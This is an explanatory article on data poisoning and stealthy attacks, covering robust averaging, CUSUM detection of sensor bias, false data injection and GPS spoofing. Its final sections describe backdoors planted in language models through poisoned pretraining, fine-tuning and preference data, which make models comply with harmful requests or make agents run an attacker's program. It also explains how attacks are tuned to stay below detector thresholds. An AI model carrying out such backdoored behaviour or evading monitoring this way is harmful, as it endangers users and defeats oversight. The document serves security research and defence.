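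Under the same conditions, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². Dividing by (1 − 2δ)² roughly doubles the error when 15 percent of workers are poisoned (δ = 0.15) and multiplies it by 25 when 40 percent are. The mean's error has no such divisor, and using the mean doesn't require guessing how many workers are poisoned.

The argument would fail if wrong labels could make A extremely large. Peng and colleagues proved that this can't happen for a simple type of classifier. They also measured A for neural networks, where it stayed limited too.

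In one set of experiments, ten workers trained a small neural network on handwritten digits. One worker was poisoned and swapped its labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. The researchers varied the share of labels it swapped and how much the workers' mixtures of digits differed. They compared the mean with several defenses, including LFighter, which is designed to detect swapped labels by grouping similar gradients and discarding the suspicious group. The model's accuracy was:

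| Workers' data | Labels the poisoned worker swapped | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | None | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Similar | All | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Different | None | 94% | 91% | 93% | 92% |
| Different | All | 83% | 81% | 83% | 94% |
| Very different | None | 95% | 80% | 92% | 87% |
| Very different | All | 85% | 73% | 83% | 82% |

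When the workers' data differed greatly, the trimmed mean did worse without an attack than the plain mean did under the full attack. This was probably because one worker held most of the examples of a particular digit, so its honest gradients looked like outliers and the trimmed mean dropped them.

LFighter did better than the mean when the workers' data differed moderately and the poisoned worker swapped all its labels. It kept accuracy at 94 percent, while the mean fell to 83 percent. In further tests with two or three poisoned workers among the ten, the mean still generally did best when each honest worker had data for only one digit. All these attacks were meant to make the model worse in general. The experiments did not test a narrower aim, such as that of a labeler who marks only doubtful pears as spoiled.

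This is a good reason to start with ordinary training for the cold store's labels and add a robust rule only if it performs better in tests on the store's own data. The case for using the trimmed mean on the thermometer readings is stronger, because a validator can type in any number the system will accept.

### When attackers choose the data

The mean did well in these experiments partly because the poisoned worker could not choose its pictures. Attackers who can invent their data are much more dangerous. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that such attackers can be as powerful as Byzantine sources in systems that give every user a personal model and tie these models to a shared one.

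The proof has two steps. First, if a Byzantine user's false gradients settle to a constant value, they have almost the same effect on the shared model as a fixed false personal model. Second, the user can teach the system this false model by supplying enough examples that fit it, because the system is built to learn any user's preferences from enough data. The proof requires each user's error to be convex (roughly, shaped like a single bowl). Most neural networks don't meet this condition, though the theory can cover the last layer of a network if the other layers are fixed.

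The researchers tried the attack on handwritten digits, with one dishonest user against ten honest users who had 6,000 pictures each. The dishonest user wanted the shared model to mistake every digit for the next one. An attack with only 2,000 invented pictures worked against a system that, like the mean, doesn't limit how much one user can change the shared model. The version that sent false gradients directly failed against a system that did set a limit, much as the geometric median does.

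The two papers reach opposite conclusions about averaging because their attackers have different powers. The cold store can keep its labelers closer to the weaker attacker by taking all the photographs itself, choosing who labels each one, and fixing how many each person labels. If labelers could upload their own photographs, the favorable results for the mean would no longer apply.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in the problems they studied, the smallest error a method can guarantee against Byzantine workers, which can send arbitrary gradients, is of the same order as the smallest it can guarantee against workers with entirely false data. A trimmed mean with momentum achieves this error. Protection against Byzantine workers is therefore not excessive, even though most real attackers can't send arbitrary gradients. Peng and colleagues reply that this analysis puts no limit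 on how far poisoned data can push the model, whereas wrong labels alone have a limited effect.

These 2024 results compare how well training finds the best model. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) instead studies generalization, or how well the finished model does on examples it has not seen. It calculates how much the model can change if one honest training example changes. A model that is very sensitive to single examples may do much worse on new examples than on those it was trained on.

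For one robust rule, they found that f workers with poisoned data among n increase this sensitivity by on the order of f/(n − f). If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can increase it by on the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). With five bad workers among fifteen, these expressions equal 0.5 and 1. With seven, they equal about 0.9 and 2.6. A Byzantine worker can do more because it sees the others' messages and can change its behavior during training, whereas a worker with poisoned data must choose the data beforehand.

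The proof of this gap doesn't cover smaller groups, such as three among twenty. But in simulations with fifteen workers, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst possible data poisoning even when fewer than a third of the workers were bad. Boudou and colleagues add that the 2022 proof of equal power was for ordinary averaging and does not apply to robust rules.

In the cold store, the validators are more like Byzantine workers, because they see one another's readings on a shared screen and can change tactics at any time. The labelers work separately and are more like workers with poisoned data. For model training, Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a worker prove that its update follows from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. This would stop Byzantine behavior but would not show that the data are true. The store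 could do something similar by automatically recording each thermometer reading before a validator can change it.

### How many attackers to expect

Researchers disagree about how much of this matters in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most experiments assume far too many attackers. They studied federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model and send only their updates to a server. Google uses it for word suggestions in its phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers controlled up to a quarter of all participants, which would mean 250 million phones. Buying that many would cost over $6 billion, at the paper's estimate of about $25 for a cheap phone.

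They consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data on up to 0.1 percent of devices, or to take full control of up to 0.01 percent. With the plain mean, accuracy on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, fell from 86.6 to 85.1 percent under the data attack and to 82.9 percent under full control. On a collection of shopping records, accuracy hardly changed under the data attack but fell from 85.4 to 76.4 percent under full control. Robust rules kept the loss to about one percentage point or less. A simple limit on the size of each update did as well as the more complicated rules.

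The researchers also tested slow, continuous poisoning by running training for 5,000 rounds with attackers in full control of 0.1 percent of devices. MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with the simple size limit fell by less than 5 percent.

This is partly because the server picks only a few devices in each round. If it picks 50 and one device in a thousand is corrupt, about 95 percent of rounds include no attacker. The cold store lacks this protection because all twenty validators take part in every round and 15 percent of them are dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues call experiments with 50 to 100 participants, at least a fifth of them corrupt, unrealistic for phones, but those experiments are closer to the cold store than their own experiments are.

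Their recommendation to limit how much data each participant supplies does apply to the store. The limit of 500 labels per person already does this for produce as a whole, but not for pears. The operator would need a separate limit for each kind of produce.

For federated learning among a few organizations, such as banks or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective, even when updates were combined with a plain mean. They consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. The LIBOR case weakens confidence in that judgment, because traders at large, regulated banks colluded.

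The study also leaves out attacks with a specific target, so it did not test a steady bias in one direction. It acknowledges that even a general loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed for a long time. A company whose model is 80 percent accurate may have no way of knowing that the model could have reached 85 percent.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues are much more pessimistic, mainly about large models such as those behind chatbots. They argue that these models need huge amounts of text from unverified users and must memorize much of it, and that honest users differ enormously. They conclude that any method that makes such a model secure must also make it much less accurate, and they call for a moratorium on rushed deployment.

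They illustrate the problem with a model that has a trillion adjustable numbers and one malicious user in a thousand. The squared distance between the estimated and true averages then can't be guaranteed to be below about a million. This may be less serious than it sounds, because if the error is spread evenly over the trillion numbers, each is off by about a thousandth, on a scale where honest values typically differ by about one. The danger is greater if attackers can concentrate the error on the few numbers that matter for one topic.

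Much of the disagreement is about fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that companies keep them out, and say that a company with millions of them should fix that before it uses federated learning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the billions of fake accounts that Facebook removed as evidence that attackers can be numerous. Both views can be right about different systems, because posting text on a website takes almost none of the money and skill needed to corrupt a phone.

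Later work partly supports each side. Peng and colleagues found the plain mean more robust than its reputation suggests, even with a tenth of the workers poisoned. That is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for data attacks. The 2025 stress tests support the pessimists' point that differences between honest sources help attackers.

The cold store has one advantage over either kind of system. Its operator owns the thermometers, knows the validators by name and can measure the true temperature at any time. El-Mhamdi and colleagues contrast user-generated text with readings from sensors that the operator owns and audits, and they accept that learning can be secure when most sources are honest and supply plenty of similar data. But the operator can't rely on dishonest validators being rare. With only twenty validators, a single dishonest one makes up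 5 percent, fifty times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones.

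## Detecting slow bias in sensor readings

The cold store's operator can measure the true temperature at any time, but is unlikely to check twenty thermometers by hand every five minutes. Between manual checks, the control system can compare each reading with a prediction. A store warms and cools at a fairly regular rate, so the system can roughly predict the next reading from the latest temperature and the state of the cooling.

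The calculation needs a model of the process, which engineers derive from physical laws or fit to past records. Suppose the estimated temperature is 2.4 °C and the cooling lowers it by 0.3 °C in five minutes. The model then predicts 2.1 °C. If the next reading is 2.6 °C, the residual (the reading minus the prediction) is +0.5 °C. A single residual of that size is within ordinary noise, but a long run of mostly positive ones would be suspicious.

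In control engineering, a bias injection attack adds a constant error to a sensor's readings. The term comes from *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* by Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), who point out that the attacker needs only limited knowledge of the plant and no information about its current state. Such a bias is detectable in principle, but it can still push the process into an unsafe state.

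### Testing one reading or a running total

The simplest test checks each residual alone and raises an alarm when

|residual| > threshold

The operator sets the threshold by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. A threshold of 1.5 °C, or three standard deviations, gives one false alarm in about 370 readings. If a validator adds 0.3 °C to every reading, alarms increase to about one in 120 readings, but each one looks just like a false alarm.

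A CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) also uses the earlier residuals. It keeps a running total, which starts at zero and changes with every reading:

new total = max(0, old total + |residual| − allowance)

When the total passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm and resets the total to zero. The allowance is a fixed amount that keeps the total near zero in normal operation, so it has to be larger than the average absolute residual of honest readings, which is 0.40 °C in the cold store.

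An allowance of 0.5 °C meets that condition but misses the validator who adds 0.3 °C. The bias makes positive residuals larger and negative ones smaller, so the average |residual| rises only from 0.40 to 0.47 °C. That is still below the allowance, so the total doesn't build up steadily and would pass a threshold of 10 °C only through a chance run of large residuals, roughly once in 10,000 readings.

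The remedy is to keep the sign of the residual:

new total = max(0, old total + residual − allowance)

Without bias, residuals now average zero, so the allowance can be much smaller. With an allowance of 0.1 °C, a bias of 0.3 °C adds an average of 0.2 °C to the total per reading, and the total passes 10 °C after about 50 readings, or a little over four hours. This total detects only readings that are too high, so the system needs a second total that subtracts each residual instead of adding it to detect readings that are too low.

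Watching both directions takes two totals instead of one, which doubles the false alarms from about one every 59,000 readings (seven months) to about one every 30,000 (three and a half months). Raising the threshold from 10 to about 10.9 °C restores the original rate, but a 0.3 °C bias then takes 54 readings to trigger the alarm instead of 50.

For a fair comparison, the single-reading test should have the same false-alarm rate as the pair of totals, which requires a threshold of 2.07 °C. The average number of readings before an alarm is then:

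| What the validator adds | Single-reading test | Signed CUSUM, both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (false alarms) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 °C | 21,000 | 450 |
| 0.3 °C | 5,100 | 50 |
| 0.4 °C | 2,400 | 34 |
| 3 °C | 1 | 4 |

The CUSUM detects a bias of 0.3 °C about a hundred times faster than the single-reading test, which is faster at catching a sudden large error. Both take almost no computation, so the operator can use both.

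Twenty thermometers produce twenty times as many false alarms as one. With the CUSUM settings above, the store would have a false alarm about every five days. Raising the threshold to about 13.7 °C would bring the whole store back to one every three and a half months, but a 0.3 °C bias would then take nearly 70 readings to detect.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent and the prediction is accurate. If someone leaves the door open and the model doesn't account for it, all twenty residuals will rise together. Before suspecting a validator, the operator should check whether an alarm comes from one thermometer or from all of them.

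### An attacker who stays below the threshold

A validator who knows the test can adapt to it. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argue that the usual measure of a detector, the share of attacks it catches, is useless against an attacker who always stays just below the threshold and so is never caught. They instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push the process per unit of time, and compare this with the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold reduces the damage but causes more false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

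By this measure, the two tests differ greatly in the cold store. Under the single-reading test, a validator who ignores the thermometer can report almost 2.07 °C above the prediction every time. Under the signed CUSUM, the lasting excess can't be more than the 0.1 °C allowance, because anything above it accumulates. Three such validators could keep the mean 0.31 °C too high under the single-reading test, but only 0.015 °C under the CUSUM. The CUSUM alone would also let through a short burst adding up to about 10 °C, but running both tests would force the validator to spread it over at least five readings.

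Urbina and colleagues ran their experiments on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. In early trials, both tests caught a false acidity reading, and the CUSUM also caught a tampered pump that the single-reading test missed. The researchers did not take these results as proof the detector was good, because nobody had designed those attacks to evade it.

They then used full knowledge of the model, the test and the threshold to attack a water tank. The false readings showed the water rising more slowly than it was. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 meters, and the tank overflows at 1.1 meters, so a gap of 0.3 meters between the true and reported levels is enough to spill water. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, and counted false alarms in a separate eight-hour run without attacks.

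With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The CUSUM prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes, a rough estimate based on only about three false alarms in the eight hours. At that rate, a single tank would produce about eight false alarms a day. Urbina and colleagues call this tolerable, but an operator with hundreds of sensors might not.

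In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes. No detector could prevent this forever. The best model of the process delayed the damage for over five minutes, compared with less than three for two simpler models. A better model therefore gives the operator more time to react, but the extra time only helps if someone is ready to respond.

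Beyond the research plant, tests with memory also had an advantage in data from a large working water utility in the US and in simulations of a power grid. In the utility data, it also helped to predict a signal using another that normally moves with it, provided the attacker controls only one of the two. In the grid simulations, a controller that corrects for accumulated error could cancel the lasting effect of a falsified command to a machine, but not that of a false sensor reading, because it uses the reading to measure the error.

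Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed nevertheless tested each reading alone.

### When the prediction follows the bias

The calculations so far assumed that the prediction doesn't depend on the suspect readings, but in practice it often does. Most predictors correct their estimate after every reading by adding a fraction of the residual. This correction keeps small errors in the model from accumulating, but it also moves the prediction toward any false reading.

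Suppose one thermometer supplies all the readings, and the predictor adds 30% of each residual to its estimate. Suppose also that a tenth of any error in the estimate disappears between readings, because heat leaking through the walls pulls the real and estimated temperatures toward the same value. If the thermometer's validator starts adding 0.4 °C, the first residual averages 0.4 °C. The estimate then rises until it is 0.3 °C too high, and the residual settles at 0.1 °C. A signed CUSUM with an allowance of 0.1 °C would need hundreds of readings to raise an alarm instead of 34.

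A smaller correction would help. If the predictor added only 0.1 of each residual, the residual would settle at 0.2 °C and the estimate would be 0.2 °C too high. But the estimate would be slower to follow real changes that the model doesn't predict, such as a door left open.

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, choose the size of this correction to counter an attacker. They consider every constant bias that would do a given amount of harm, find the one that is hardest to detect, and choose the correction that makes it as detectable as possible. They measure detectability with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which describes how different two probability distributions are. For normally distributed residuals from one sensor, the divergence is half the square of the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation. In the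 example with the 0.3 correction, a standard deviation of 0.5 °C gives a divergence of 0.32 when the attack starts and 0.02 once the residual has settled.

They proved that a standard predictor, the Kalman filter, is the best choice at the moment an attack starts, whichever sensors the attacker controls. The filter corrects its estimate according to how uncertain the estimate and the reading are. For a bias that has lasted a long time, they had to use approximate methods to find good settings, which they demonstrated on a thermal system. The approach covers only linear systems with normally distributed noise. In the cold store, correcting the estimate with all twenty thermometers is simpler and solves most of the problem, because three validators can then raise the estimate by at most 0.06 °C.

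Some processes have nothing like the leaking walls. In a closed tank, for example, the water level changes only when someone adds or removes water. A constant bias there eventually disappears from the residuals, because the estimate rises by the full amount of the bias. An attacker who slowly increases the bias can move the estimate further. If each correction is 0.3 of the residual, keeping the residual at 0.1 centimeters makes the estimate drift by 0.03 centimeters per reading, or 3 centimeters after 100 readings.

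*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that if an attacker shifts the residual by a constant amount, the error levels off in a process that returns to equilibrium but can grow without limit in one that accumulates. In a process that diverges on its own, the error would grow even faster, but the false readings would soon stop looking normal.

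The cold store's air temperature returns to equilibrium, but its weekly recalibration accumulates errors, because nothing pulls the thermometers' settings back.

### False readings that fit the model

A group of attackers can sometimes bias their readings without changing the residuals. Suppose one person at the store weighs arriving pears, another weighs what leaves, and a third weighs the stock. The stock should grow by the arrivals minus the departures. If the people weighing the arrivals and the stock each report 50 kilograms too little, the figures still balance, so the residuals would not show that 50 kilograms of pears had gone missing.

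Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for power grids, where a control center estimates the state of the network from many meters. The usual model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities the center wants to estimate, and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that describes how each reading depends on x. The center calculates an estimate x̂, and the residual is z − Hx̂.

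Suppose an attacker wants to change the estimate by c, and adds Hc to the readings. The new estimate is x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The residual is the same as before the attack, however large c is. A lower threshold or a CUSUM can't help, because both use only the residual.

The attack can require falsifying only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated standard test networks. In the largest, which had 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually introduce a chosen error into one estimated quantity by falsifying ten meters, or less than 1 percent.

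In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the attacker must know the network's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in well-guarded control centers. Many of the meters are also in protected places, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. The proof also relies on a simplified linear model that is less accurate for large grids. But an attacker who can't match the model exactly can still introduce an error small enough to pass as ordinary measurement noise.

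In the cold store, H is simple because all twenty thermometers measure one temperature. A false addition leaves no residual only if it is the same on all twenty, so three validators can't completely hide a bias. If the operator divides the store into four separate zones, five validators are enough to shift one zone's estimated temperature without leaving a residual. In a zone with a single thermometer, one validator would be enough. The operator can look for such weak points by counting how many people would have to lie to change each estimated quantity without causing a contradiction.

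An attacker who can falsify both the commands to the machines and the readings that come back has even more freedom. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes how such an attacker can change a plant's behavior without raising an alarm. Validators can't mount this attack because they have no access to the commands.

### Recovering the truth when some sensors lie

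Detecting a false reading is easier than finding the correct value. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) showed that a system's true state can be recovered exactly, whatever the corrupt sensors report, only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupt. For almost all systems, the maximum is the largest whole number below half, which would be nine of the store's twenty thermometers.

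The proof again compares two situations that produce the same data. Suppose only ten sensors would give different readings in state A and state B. In the first situation, the true state is A, but five of the ten are corrupt and report what they would in state B. In the second, the true state is B, but the other five are corrupt and report what they would in state A. The readings are identical, so no method can tell which state is real. To correct for q corrupt sensors, a system therefore needs more than 2q sensors that give different readings for each pair of states.

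A sensor counts if its readings can distinguish the states at any time during the record. A model of the process helps by linking each state to later readings. A thermometer at the far end of a corridor may give no information about a warm room now, but it will a few minutes later, when the air reaches it.

The system recovers the state by searching for the one that explains all the readings with the fewest corrupt sensors. This search is generally impractical for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

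The theorem assumes that the model is linear, exactly known and free of noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. These assumptions matter a great deal for slow bias. Without noise, uncorrupted thermometers agree perfectly, so even a bias of 0.01 °C would stand out. With noise of 0.5 °C, the system can't recover the temperature exactly even if no sensor is corrupt, and a bias of 0.4 °C is easy to miss in a single round. So although no method works beyond the limit of one-half, a small bias can be hard to correct even with fewer corrupt sensors.

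### How one false source can take over

Many systems combine different kinds of sensors and give more weight to those that seem most reliable at the time. A self-driving car may use GPS, motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light so the car can compare them with a map. Engineers generally expected this combination, called sensor fusion, to protect the car against false GPS signals.

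*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested the fusion software in Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The software used a Kalman filter and rejected any measurement too far from its current estimate. The researchers took a recorded drive, searched for the most harmful false GPS signals in each ten-second stretch, and measured how far those signals could move the car's estimated position sideways.

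In 71 percent of cases, even the strongest attack moved the position estimate by less than 50 centimeters. A vehicle has to drift about 90 centimeters to leave a local road, so fusion provided real protection. With artificial data free of sensor noise, the strongest attack moved the estimate by less than 8 centimeters.

But in 14 percent of the stretches, the error grew exponentially to over 2 meters, because the false GPS signal gradually became the main influence on the estimate. The estimate eventually moved so far that the software's outlier check, which should have removed the false GPS signal, rejected the correct lidar measurements instead.

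These take-overs happened when the filter was relatively uncertain about its position. The cold store could have the same weakness if it used a Kalman filter. The weight the filter gives a new reading is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of its current estimate and R is the variance of the reading. The outlier test that Shen and colleagues describe accepts a reading if its squared residual is at most 3.84 times P + R. With reading noise of 0.5 °C, R is 0.25, and the effect of one false reading depends strongly on P:

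| State of the store | Typical error of the estimate | Weight of the next reading | Largest residual accepted | Largest shift from one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.1 °C | 4% | 1.0 °C | 0.04 °C |
| After a power cut | 0.5 °C | 50% | 1.4 °C | 0.69 °C |

When uncertainty is higher, each reading gets more weight and the test accepts larger lies. Here one validator has about 18 times as much influence after a power cut as on a normal day. The banks' influence on LIBOR grew for a similar reason during the financial crisis. After an interruption, the operator could wait for readings from several thermometers before letting the system act on the estimate.

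Shen and colleagues also built an attack that waits until the car's position estimate is uncertain, then increases the false signal. On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attempt, it pushed the estimated position far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts. On the one drive where the researchers compared the two methods, random false signals succeeded in about 4 percent of attempts.

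The 97 percent figure assumes the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying many. When they chose the settings beforehand using other drives, the success rate was about 84 percent. They tested the attack on recordings and in a simulator, not on a real car. The other two fusion programs they attacked were much less accurate, so Apollo was the only one tested that companies might use in a real self-driving car. Baidu's team published the fusion design in 2018, so the software may have changed since.

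The researchers suggest checking the position against an independent source, such as a camera that follows the lane markings. This would probably detect the attack, but the car would still have to act safely without a reliable position. Responding safely is easier in the cold store, where the cooling can stay at its last setting for a few minutes while someone reads a trusted thermometer.

### Detectors that learn what is normal

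Engineers increasingly train a detector on records of normal operation instead of writing a model of the process. These detectors can find patterns across many sensors that nobody thought to describe, but they can also have gaps that ordinary tests don't reveal.

In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) studied data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Their first detector flagged 82.8 percent of random changes to a single channel and gave false alarms 3.2 percent of the time. They then paired groups of one to four channels with each of four decisions that depended on the data, such as whether the cooler was working properly. In 64.7 percent of these pairs, small coordinated changes to the channels could influence the decision while barely changing the detector's output.

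The cause is close to what Liu and colleagues found in power grids. The detector reduced 85 measurements to eight numbers before testing them, which meant that many different changes to the measurements gave the same eight numbers. A version that kept all 85 measurements had no such blind spots. In a separate test on crop data, the detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible groups of sources. Directly checking two of the five sources removed all the harmful blind spots.

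A blind spot doesn't guarantee a successful attack. The calculation applies to very small changes, and when the researchers made larger changes to the hydraulic data, typically about half raised an alarm. They also assumed an attacker with full access to the detector, although attacks planned on an imitation of it often kept much of their effect. Two more advanced learned detectors had no complete blind spots, but each missed harmful changes in at least 24 of the combinations tested, every time the researchers retrained it. It is therefore useful for operators to test a detector with changes that would affect a particular decision, because a high score against random faults can be misleading.

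In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) propose a detector based on the idea that an honest value should be close to a weighted average of the values just before it. They prove a limit on false alarms for attackers who act intermittently, and show that the detector rarely misses attacks above a certain strength. Neither result helps much against the cold store's validators, because the validators add a small amount to every reading, so the recent average contains the same bias as the newest value.

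Learned detectors have another weakness, which is that the training records may already be corrupt. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on data from the SWaT research plant, where Urbina and colleagues had run their experiments. They added records of attacks to the training data as if they were normal, and measured the result with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Adding just 1 percent had these effects on the four detectors that suffered most:

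| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 with 1% attack records added |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that reconstructs sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Angle-based detection | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.34 |

All four had been among the five best detectors on clean data. The three below the neural network compare each reading with the closest training examples, so a few mislabeled attacks can make similar attacks look normal. Simpler methods that summarize the whole data set declined much less. Principal component analysis, for example, started at 0.81 and never fell by more than 0.05, even when the researchers added 10 percent.

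Random noise in the training data had little effect, but Ozbek and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the detectors can cope with a persistent bias. They used data from only one plant and set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a real operator may not have.

A persistent bias in the training data is the most worrying case for the cold store. Suppose the three validators were already adding 0.4 °C when engineers recorded that data. If the model predicts each thermometer separately, it will predict the raised readings, so the residuals will average zero. A CUSUM would then raise an alarm only if the validators stopped adding the 0.4 °C. The operator can avoid this by fitting the first model to readings from a trusted thermometer and comparing each retrained model with the first before using it.

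## Judging how much poisoned data it takes to change a trained model

Poisoned records can blind a detector, and poisoned labels could bias the classifier that sorts the cold store's produce. The amount of poison this takes varies widely across published experiments. In one, less than two millionths of the training data was enough, while in another the attacker supplied at least two-fifths of it. The amounts differ mainly because the attackers controlled different things (whole documents, labels, rankings of answers or users' ratings) and had different aims. Some wanted a backdoor, which a trigger activates, while others wanted a steady bias that needs no trigger.

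Researchers measure poisoned data by count, the number of poisoned examples, or by share, the count divided by the total number of examples. If the store hired forty more labelers, a dishonest one would still supply 500 labels a month, but their share would fall from 2.5 to 1.25 percent. The extra labelers would help only against an attack whose success depends on share.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

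In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Researchers used to assume that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining text, often 0.1 percent. For a large model, that share is an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed safer.

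Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that this reasoning fails for at least some backdoors. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In the main comparison, each model read about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The largest models therefore read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Into this text the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase.

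The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse writing, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

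They then planted a backdoor in a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, which switched its language from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the new training data from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When training continued on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Fine-tuning, a step in post-training where a model learns from sample answers, is closer to what happens in the cold store, because companies often get those answers from outside contractors. In the fine-tuning experiments, the backdoor made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's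 public fine-tuning service. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as models trained on clean data.

The number of poisoned examples probably matters so much because clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict them. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may make up for some of the dilution.

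These were simple, low-stakes backdoors, and the researchers warn that more complicated behavior may need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training.

### Backdoors that survive post-training

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both with a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned, and then used only clean data to train the models as agents that type commands into a computer.

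The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a company's name in an ordinary file path, which can turn up without any help from the attacker. The figures below are the percentage of prompts containing the trigger for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts:

| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
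|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were much more vulnerable. Post-training on safety examples barely helped. For the largest model and the company name, the success rate fell only from 92.0 percent after fine-tuning to 91.3 percent after the safety stage. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the problem did not show in their scores on ordinary tests.

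The backdoor was also hard to see right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It appeared only after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. An operator who tests a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it should test it again afterwards.

The main experiments used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. The attack still worked occasionally at a share of 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments can't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the training data.

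An attacker may not need to go through the web. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a warning Microsoft published in November, describes how poisoned post-training datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead coding agents to run malicious code. If the cold store's operator builds on somebody else's model or dataset, the supplier is a contributor too, like the labelers.

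### Rankings and ratings

Many companies train assistants on preferences. A person compares two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In the older method, a separate reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the choices without a reward model.

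Early experiments showed that both methods can be attacked, though they differed in how much poisoned data was needed. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger that made a model obey harmful requests. Corrupting about 0.5 percent of the rankings was enough to compromise the reward model, but it took about 5 percent for the backdoor to carry over to the language model. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, found that 0.5 percent was enough to plant a backdoor in a language model trained without a reward model.

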